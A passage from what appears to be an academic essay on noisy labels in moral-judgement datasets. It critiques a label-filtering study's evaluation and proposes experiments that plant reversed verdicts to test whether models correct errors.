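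$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}.$$

With $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.5$, the score is $-0.375$, which marks the label as suspect. Removing the lowest-scoring labels improved accuracy on all three collections, while removing the same number at random did not. Removing the most disputed texts clearly improved accuracy only on the tweets.

This does not show that the trained models had become better at correcting errors. Mokhberian and colleagues removed the noisy labels before splitting the data into training and test sets, so the test became easier too. Suppose a fifth of the texts are disputed, and a classifier is right on 90 per cent of the clear texts and 50 per cent of the disputed ones. Its accuracy is 82 per cent. Deleting the disputed texts from the test raises this to 90 per cent, even if the classifier has not changed. Random removal leaves the mix of clear and disputed texts unchanged, so comparing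 the results with those from random removal does not correct for this.

Removing labels that differ from those on similar texts is also risky for moral verdicts. A story about breaking a promise made under threat may closely resemble one about breaking an ordinary promise, and the method would then delete the label that marks the justified exception. It would keep the lenient verdicts on narrators' stories, because those stories resemble each other and have the same label. Mokhberian and colleagues similarly note that filtering could remove the labels of particular groups of people, and suggest adjusting for this.

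### How to test for correction in moral verdicts

None of these three studies of moral models planted known errors in the training verdicts and checked whether the model corrected them. Such an experiment would start with stories on which nearly everyone agrees. The researcher would reverse some verdicts at random and others according to a pattern, such as who tells the story. All three explanations predict that a model would correct the random reversals, so the patterned ones would better distinguish between the explanations.

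| Source of the correction | Planted leniency toward narrators | Small edits that change the correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging out slips | The model repeats it | The model often misses them |
| Knowledge from pretraining | The model may resist it | The model follows them even before it trains on the verdicts |
| A rule learned from the verdicts | The model repeats it if the rule includes the narrator | The model begins to follow them during training |

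The researcher would also need to test the model before it trained on the verdicts. Otherwise, a model that could already answer correctly would seem to have cleaned the labels. Training a second network from scratch would show how much correction is possible without pretraining.

Close cases need a different standard, because people disagree on the answer. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model should capture a person's considered rules and ignore noise in how the person applies them. A researcher could therefore ask people to explain their rules, then check whether a model trained on their quick verdicts matches those rules better than the verdicts do. But in interviews with 20 people about who should receive a kidney, four changed their opinions while talking and six were unsure of some judgements. The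 researcher would first have to decide which of a person's answers count as considered, and only then could measure whether the model had improved on the rest.
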